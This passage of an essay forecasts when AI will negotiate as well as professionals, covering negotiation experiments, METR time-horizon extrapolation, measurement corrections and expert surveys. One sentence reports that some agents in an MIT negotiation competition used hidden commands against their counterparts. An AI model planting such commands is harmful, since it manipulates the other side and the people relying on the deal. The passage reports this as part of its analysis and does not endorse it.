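| Choi and colleagues | Borrowers | Professional callers | Overdue loans |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People open to persuasion | Debate champions, professional canvassers | Donations, in the canvassing part |

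At the test level, AI has matched trained people in haggling over price, though there is some doubt about how much of GPT-5's result came from playing the buyer. In negotiations over several issues, the result is closer to the threshold. The illustrative question for this level was whether AI gains at least 95% as much against trained people as they gain against each other. When two students negotiate, their shares average half the pie. GPT-5's share of 46.2% is about 92% of that, so it would fall just short if its negotiations with students produced the same size of pie as those between two students. It would pass if the pie was about 3% larger. That seems likely, because pairs of GPT-5 created a pie about 11% larger than pairs of students did in the similar exercise, but Zhu and colleagues had no student pairs for comparison in this one.

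A strict judge couldn't answer yes to that question on this evidence anyway. A yes requires 200 negotiations with randomly assigned roles, and only 55 of the students' 144 completed sessions with GPT-5 had them. But researchers already know how to run this experiment, and mostly need to do a larger, tidier version. OpenAI has also released newer models since GPT-5. Anyone who denies that AI can reach the test level now has to rely on a small, statistically uncertain difference in one exercise.

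These experiments don't test AI at the professional level, because none of them had an AI negotiate for a client with serious money at stake and compared the outcome with what working negotiators achieved. If the 2011 finding that trained students do about as well as professionals holds up, the choice of human opponent matters less. The experiments would still leave out talks by voice or in person, clients whose wishes are unclear, and counterparts who will remember next year how the last negotiation went. The two studies that compared AI with professionals cover a little of this ground, but one found AI well ahead and the other found it behind, so people can reasonably disagree about how AI would do.

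The office market was a small but complete example of the delegation level, because agents closed every deal on their own. Anthropic added that it does not think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world. The participants risked little, at most an item like a snowboard. A company's willingness to let software sign its contracts depends on much more than how well the software bargains.

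## Extrapolating from progress in language models

The negotiation experiments show roughly where AI stands, but to give a date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast it is improving. The best-known measure of that comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

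### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks, for a total of more than 2,500 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, a kind of average that is less affected by one very slow person. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they used their own estimates.

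Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each agent's results:

*p = σ(β × (log h − log t))*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, *β* sets how steeply success falls with length, and *σ* converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The odds of success are therefore *(h ÷ t)* to the power *β*, which makes them even when the task is as long as the horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.86, a 24-minute task is five times shorter than the horizon. Five to the power 0.86 is about 4, and odds of four to one are an 80% chance, so the model's 80% horizon is 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six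 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Among tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon, the model may solve some every time and others never. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

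The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on that scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimate that it doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

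The estimated doubling time depends on which years are used to fit the trend. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, down from 109 with the old set. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days. Later estimates have been closer to four months, which is also the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

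### From a trend to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, a date takes one line of arithmetic:

*time to target = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)*

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the task's length to the current horizon. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A working month is about 160 hours, or 13.3 times as long, so it is 3.7 doublings away. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, so a working month at that success rate is 5.7 doublings away.

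| Starting point | Doubling time | Time to a 160-hour horizon | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 196 days | 24 months | February 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | 4 months | 23 months | April 2028 |

The first three rows share a starting point and target, but their dates span 13 months. A forecaster who uses the 196-day figure is assuming that the recent speed-up was temporary, while one who uses the 89-day figure is assuming that it will last. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that a one-month horizon would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Every row in the table gives an earlier date than that, because progress since then has been faster than the long-run trend.

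Longer horizons are also hard to measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for these readings, and Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to a working year of 2,000 hours but leaves out every model above 16 hours. It presents its dates as conditional on the trend continuing, "not a forecast of product replacement".

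METR has since revised the tasks again. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A forecaster who uses the new readings should take both the starting point and the doubling time from them, because mixing new and old horizons would mean counting the change of tasks as progress or decline.

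### What measurement errors do to the date

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the horizon, overestimating the horizon by a given factor delays the target date by a fixed amount. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the target date is one doubling time later. If it is a tenth, and the horizon doubles every four months, the date is about 13 months later. This is the main reason people who trust the trend worry little about the exact length of the horizon. Kwa and colleagues argue that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, AI agents would within a decade be doing a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

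Several reanalyses estimate the size of these errors. In a March note, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and so could have appeared in a model's training data, lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human completion times, which METR treats as exact although some tasks had only a few successful attempts. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

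The horizon needs larger corrections depending on whose working time it measures. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

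In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes the same complaint on a larger scale, comparing benchmark horizons with records of real work inside AI companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. METR had not measured the newest models' benchmark horizon, so Naam estimated it from their scores on a general capability index. His estimate was 33 times the 16 minutes at OpenAI.

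Requiring high reliability shortens the horizon even more. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, but two models give rough estimates. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the logistic curve makes the 50% horizon about 207 times as long as the 99% horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. On that model, the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two models give a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes and ten minutes, respectively.

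| Correction | Horizon shrinks by a factor of | Doublings lost | Delay at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different curve for the same results | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2 to 3 months |
| Opus 4.6 without the public tasks | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3 months |
| Human times systematically too long | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5 months |
| An insider's working time, not a contractor's | 5 to 18 | 2.3 to 4.2 | 9 to 17 months |
| Real tasks at OpenAI, 80% success | 33 | 5.0 | 20 months |
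| 99% success, not 50% | 69 to 207 | 6.1 to 7.7 | 24 to 31 months |

The delays overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. Part of the gap at OpenAI, for example, presumably exists because its researchers are insiders. The estimates of these delays also hold only if the corrected horizon grows as fast as the benchmark horizon, which Naam denies. With those reservations, high reliability on real work should arrive years after the date that a headline extrapolation gives, but probably not decades after.

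### Whether a software trend applies to other work

All of this concerns software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method, with less robust data, to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR reports similar exponential trends in these domains but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude are about ten doublings, which would take 40 months at four months each. A forecast based on the software trend could therefore be off by several years for a field that nobody has measured, such as negotiation, which could be ahead of the average or behind it.

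Two tests of broader professional work show how much results depend on the choice of task. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, takes tasks from 44 occupations, including purchasing agents and lawyers. Professionals compare an AI's document with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as product designs and animations. The best agent at launch completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept.

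Both scores are more than a year old, and companies have released much stronger models since, so neither shows how good AI is now, but the contrast between them is still informative. A GDPval task comes with its instructions and files and ends with one piece of work, while a freelance project can fail because of a single unusable file. Neither test involves bargaining, so a purchasing agent's task in GDPval might produce an analysis of bids but wouldn't include negotiating with suppliers.

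A low score on a hard test has also been a poor guide to how long the test will stay hard. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the top models score close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues published METR's method in March 2025, and by May 2026 even an enlarged set of tasks was too easy for the best model.

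Some of this speed comes from the way people build tests. Kwa and colleagues point out that designers often choose questions because current models fail them, which makes the models look further from human ability than they are on ordinary work. The rapid rise in scores that follows partly corrects that impression. Saturation of a test within two years therefore doesn't mean that AI will take over a profession in that time, though failure on a test today is still weak evidence that AI will always fail it.

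### Why an hour of bargaining is different from an hour of coding

Task length works as a measure of difficulty in software because long programming tasks usually have many steps that depend on each other. METR's standard example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

Negotiations can be long for other reasons. One side may stall because it expects a better offer next week or because its director is on holiday. A skilled negotiator might finish in ten minutes what takes a weak one all afternoon, or might deliberately keep talking to learn what the other side wants. Negotiations over a used car and the sale of a company could each take an hour, and we couldn't tell from the time alone which was harder. METR also defines a task's length by how long a successful attempt takes, but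 most negotiations end with a better or worse deal, without a clear point at which someone has succeeded.

The results in *PieArena* fit this suspicion. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, quoted as 4 hours 50 minutes in AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), was about twice GPT-5's. Yet without the harness, pairs of GPT-5 created much more value in the job exercise than pairs of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2, a later model, also did slightly worse than GPT-5. Three models are too few to prove that horizons are useless for predicting negotiation, but ranking these three by horizon would have given the wrong order.

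Even in software, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and estimates from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more generally that no scale of AI capability exists on which one more unit always means the same improvement. The straight line on METR's chart describes results on METR's tasks, and converting it into a measure of how much better AI has become requires an extra assumption.

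Negotiation also lacks an easy, reliable check of success. A program can test code automatically, but it can't test how good a price agreed with a supplier is, because the supplier keeps its limit secret. This hinders training as well as measurement. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. As Newsroom America explains, this technique is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

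Negotiation exercises with payoff sheets are an exception, because a computer can score them exactly. A developer could generate millions of them and train a model against copies of itself, much as Lewis and colleagues did with a simple bargaining game in 2017. Progress at the test level may therefore be fast once a company decides to work on it, as in coding, but negotiations at the professional level have no payoff sheet to score them by.

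Unlike a faulty program being repaired, a negotiating counterpart also adapts. Suppose an AI buyer gets excellent prices in its first month, but its suppliers then notice that it always concedes after a third refusal and begin refusing three times. The AI's results would fall even if the suppliers were no better at negotiating in general. The hidden commands that some agents used in the MIT competition are an extreme case of this. A horizon measured on a fixed set of tasks can't capture such adaptation, and METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with another person.

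Some consequences also arrive late, such as the lasting shortfall in the Chinese debt-collection study. With a yearly supply contract, a developer would learn only once a year whether the supplier felt cheated. Training that needs thousands of outcomes can't wait that long, so developers would have to use a substitute, such as a rating of how satisfied the other side sounds, and hope that it predicts the real result.

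The last difference is private context. An experienced buyer knows that a certain supplier always exaggerates its costs in spring, and that her own factory manager will accept late delivery but won't say so. Much of this is never written down. The contractors who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers could at least read the code, but a newcomer to a business relationship may be unable to catch up by working longer, because the information comes only from having been there. AI may gain some of this context when companies let it read years of email and listen to meetings, but that depends more on access than on the model's ability.

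For these reasons, the formula can't predict when AI will negotiate as well as professionals. An hour of bargaining was already shorter than the best models' horizons in 2025, so applying the formula naively would give a date in the past. If the trend holds, AI should keep improving quickly at preparation, analyzing offers and drafting terms, because these resemble the tasks METR measures. To find a trend for bargaining itself, a forecaster would need to run the same exercises with each new generation of models against people and record how much money the client gains. The share of the largest possible joint gain will soon stop being a useful measure, since GPT-5 is already within four points of the maximum.

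### Whether progress will continue

Those who extrapolate rely mainly on how steady the trend has been. METR says an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no evidence of the growth slowing. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves. If that holds generally, the features that make negotiation hard should delay AI without stopping it. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of very advanced AI, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable systems.

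The trend has also survived a change in how companies improve their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a graph from OpenAI of how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. If he is right, overall progress continued while pretraining stalled. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

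Some people expect the trend to speed up because AI now helps to build AI. METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to assess this. They estimated that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. If a four-month doubling time shortened by the same factor, to about two months, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to a working month in about eight months instead of 15. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

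Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But spending covers more than training compute, so the two findings may be compatible.

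Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Those staff have seen more of the unreleased systems, but they also have a stronger motive to believe in them.

Critics of extrapolation generally don't dispute that benchmark scores are rising. Naam argues that benchmarks measure the wrong thing and that the gap between benchmark results and real work is widening, because the length of task that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark extrapolations predicted. OpenAI's own summary of the data, in *Research acceleration* (2026), gives a more favourable impression. Success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in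 March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at those modest success rates more than doubled in seven months.

Both of these accounts can be right, because AI may be improving quickly on tasks it used to fail but slowly at eliminating the last fifth of failures. The slow progress matters more to a company deciding whether to delegate negotiations, because a person has to check every deal as long as nobody knows which ones are bad. The averages also hide large differences between tasks within a single company. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

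Another worry is that the progress depends on spending that can't keep growing. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000. These are totals, so they may reflect more tasks rather than more expensive ones. But METR's time horizons count a success the same however much it cost, and a $10,000 supplier renewal doesn't justify spending much on AI. Short typed negotiations are cheap to run, so this objection applies more to agents that research a supplier for days than to the negotiation itself.

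The most relevant doubt for negotiation is whether the current method works only where a computer can mark the answer. Ord notes that all of METR's original tasks could be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR's November update tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff thought none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. These results show a current weakness, but several generations of models would have to attempt the same tasks before the results could show that it is permanent.

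The two sides expect different things over the next year. Starting from Naam's figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI in October 2026, the 80% horizon on real work would reach a little over two hours by October 2027 with a four-month doubling time, or about 50 minutes with a seven-month one. If that horizon is still below half an hour while benchmark horizons have kept doubling, Naam's case will be much stronger. If scores on METR's judgement tasks rise as fast as those on its coding tasks, that would favour the extrapolators, as long as the cost per task doesn't rise at a similar rate. In negotiation, the most informative result would be a new model doing clearly better than its predecessor against experienced people who have already had months to learn how AI bargains.

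## Expert forecasts and how accurate they have been

Without a measured trend for bargaining against people, a forecaster has to rely partly on judgement to estimate the date, usually from surveys of AI researchers. These researchers know the technology well, but most have no training in forecasting. A long-running study by Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. Technology may be easier to predict than politics because progress in many fields has been fairly regular. An average of many people's guesses is also usually more accurate than one person's guess.

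### How the surveys work

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, inviting people who have recently published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted from two machine-learning conferences responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which received responses from 2,778 authors who had published at five conferences and in a journal. Each respondent answers only some of the questions. In 2023, each person considered four of the 39 tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task.

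The researchers ask respondents when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, regardless of whether any lab would. This is a lower bar than current capability, since the system need not exist yet, and a far lower bar than adoption.

Researchers can ask for a date in two ways. In a fixed-probability question, they give a probability and ask for a year, such as the year by which the task has a 50% chance of being feasible. In a fixed-year question, they give a period, usually 10, 20 or 50 years, and ask for the probability. Both concern the same rise in probability over time, so a consistent person's answers would match, but fixed-year questions usually produce later dates. In 2023, when asked about all human tasks, people who got the fixed-year version put the 50% point 34 years away, and people who got the fixed-probability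 version put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and her colleagues give each to half of the respondents and weight the two equally.

To combine the answers, the researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then average the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose three experts give a 90%, 30% and 15% chance that a task will be feasible by 2030. The average is 45%, so the published date will probably be soon after 2030, even though two of the three think the task is likely to take longer. An average of 10% is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that everyone gives 10%, or that a fifth of the respondents give 50% and the rest give 0%.

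A single year also hides how uncertain people are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving at least two years, each with its probability. In its example, experts put the chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

### The 2016 dates that have come due

The 2016 respondents expected 20 of 32 narrow tasks to be feasible within ten years. The table shows some of their best-known predicted dates for tasks and occupations.

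| Work | Year with a 50% chance | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 | Due, probably met for major languages |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 | Due, almost certainly met |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Working in retail | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |

The verdicts on translation and essays are judgement calls. Levermore (2023), who checked the 32 tasks for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, decided that AI had done neither by February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. By September 2025, the best model was close to matching professionals in the GDPval test, so it should easily get high marks for a school essay. The translation task compared AI with bilingual people, and it is hard to argue that today's best models are worse than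 most of them at translating between languages such as English and Spanish. A strict judge might still require AI to do as well in rarer languages.

Both dates therefore look about right or slightly late. But these two successes are weak evidence that the 2053 date for surgery is accurate, because a forecaster who predicts well eight years ahead can still predict poorly 37 years ahead.

### Why the wording moves the date by decades

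Researchers in every round have given very different answers to two questions that sound almost the same. One asks when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. The other asks when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labour. These are the years in which the pooled forecasts reach 50%:

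| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

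The gap is strange because an occupation is made of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Respondents to both questions were also told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service that are meant to be done by a human. Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the contradictory answers.

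Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people give dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking about a hard example may lead them to give a later date for all occupations. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may forget the instruction and answer about adoption.

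*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that full automation of labor should come only slightly later than high-level machine intelligence. If a company automated everyone except its chief executive, that person would slow the business down, and a rival that had automated the chief executive too could drive it out of the market. This is a reasonable argument about how quickly companies would adopt AI, but the survey questions are about feasibility. There is a simpler reason to expect a short gap in feasibility, which is that the two events are nearly the same by definition.

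Definitions can also change when other people report the results. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues cite the gap of more than 69 years as an example of a framing effect, but they describe high-level machine intelligence as doing "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues deliberately replaced it with a more demanding one in 2016. A reader who trusted the report's wording would think that researchers expected a much easier milestone in 2047.

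A forecaster interested in a single task should ask about that task and be wary of any date for the whole job. Experts would probably give a much earlier date if asked when AI will negotiate supply prices as well as a professional than if asked when AI will replace purchasing managers, and part of the difference would come from the wording alone.

### Who answers

The share of invited researchers who respond has fallen from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks may not bother to open such a survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2016 by comparing respondents with a random sample of non-respondents, and found the two groups similar in citations, seniority, gender and country. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out a difference in opinions,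 because nobody can look up the opinions of non-respondents.

The largest known difference among experts' forecasts in 2016 was between regions where they had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Experts' citation counts and seniority did not predict their forecasts. The two groups' estimates were less than half a year apart for truck driving, which both expected AI to do in about a decade, but ten years apart for retail sales. By 2023, the gap on all tasks between people who had studied in Asia and everyone else was 11 years.

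The surveys probably also miss many people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Field and colleagues found that researchers at these companies were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were. Including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier, though not necessarily more accurate.

Specialists in neighbouring fields gave similar dates, at least in the early surveys. Grace and colleagues compare their 2016 results with a 2017 survey in which Toby Walsh asked robotics and AI experts an almost identical question about human-level AI. The median answers were 2065 for the roboticists and 2061 for the AI experts, against 2057 for Grace's machine-learning researchers. (The 2061 in the table above comes from averaging whole curves, so the method of pooling alone appears to move the date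 by four years.)

### What they were asked about negotiation

None of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey is negotiation or persuasion. The nearest are winning the World Series of Poker and serving bank customers by phone. Poker involves bluffing and hidden information, but players cannot make a deal that leaves both of them better off. Phone service involves talking to strangers, usually without haggling. Respondents expected AI to be able to win at poker by 2019 and gave phone service an even chance of being feasible by 2022. Levermore judged in 2023 that AI had managed the poker but not the phone service. Among the occupations, retail salesperson is closest, and the forecast date for it was 2031.

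The 2023 survey repeated all 32 tasks and added seven. At least six of the new ones involve programming, AI research, mathematics or wiring a house. Researchers expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, but they thought it would be 17 years before AI could install the wiring in a new home and 19 before it could write a high-quality machine-learning paper.

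These surveys offer little direct help in predicting when AI will take over negotiation. The 2047 and 2042 dates are for the last and hardest task, and AI could take over negotiation at any time before then.

### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score is a way to compare forecasters who gave different probabilities. In the following invented example, two people each made three forecasts, and only the first event happened.

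| Event | Happened? | First forecaster | Squared error | Second forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI out-haggles business students | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 2% | 0.96 |
| Most large firms delegate routine renewals | No | 40% | 0.16 | 2% | 0.00 |
| AI negotiates a merger alone | No | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.00 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.07** | | **0.32** |

The second forecaster was nearly certain that none of the three events would happen, and was right about two. That still earns a worse score than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, because the scoring penalizes a confident mistake so heavily. Forecasts of 2% are justified only if about one in 50 of the events happens.

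Levermore applied this method to the 2016 survey. He took the median answers to the fixed-probability questions and checked which of the 32 tasks AI had done by February 2023. Because "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work, he counted only forecasts for the first five and a half years. By his reckoning, the experts had expected about nine tasks to be done, and AI had done ten. Here are his estimates and verdicts, grouped by the probability the experts gave:

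| Probability given | Tasks | Expected to be done | Judged done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The experts' Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. So on average they were neither clearly too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, which worsened the score to 0.31. This suggests the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first, although he tried only one shuffle and another might have scored better.

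The experts' score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.215 they would have scored by giving every task a 31% chance. That figure is the share of tasks AI turned out to do (10 of 32), which nobody knew in 2016. Levermore's method also rounded the experts' probabilities down, so a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10%. A finer calculation would probably improve their score a little.

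The verdicts are uncertain too. Levermore's 90% confidence interval for the number of tasks done ran from 7 to 15. If he had judged one more of the tasks scored at 10% to be done, the experts' score would have risen by 0.025. That is nearly the whole gap between their actual score and the score they would have had with dates 1.2 times sooner (0.24). The record is good enough to reject the claim that the experts were hopeless, but 32 tasks are too few to show whether their dates should be 20% earlier or later.

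The individual errors are more useful to someone forecasting a particular task. Levermore found that progress had been faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The experts gave an even chance of AI writing good Python code, transcribing speech as well as humans and answering open-ended questions well by 2026, and he judged that AI could do all three by early 2023. They also expected AI to play Angry Birds better than any human by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2022. Neither had happened, though few people were trying to build the Angry Birds program.

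### Signs that forecasts have been too late

The dates for all tasks have only moved earlier. In 2016, researchers thought the 50% point was 45 years away. Eight years later, in 2024, they thought it was 18 years away, so the expected wait had shortened by 27 years. Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new, but if the dates were unbiased, some of the changes should have been towards later dates. Three changes are too few to prove a bias, and most of the movement came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

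Forecasts for specific tasks have been steadier. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 tasks included in both years moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. People seem to revise their forecasts much less for a concrete task than for "everything", which is another reason to ask about a single task.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, all three groups forecast METR's time horizons. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half.

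| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Even chance of an eight-hour 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| AI experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

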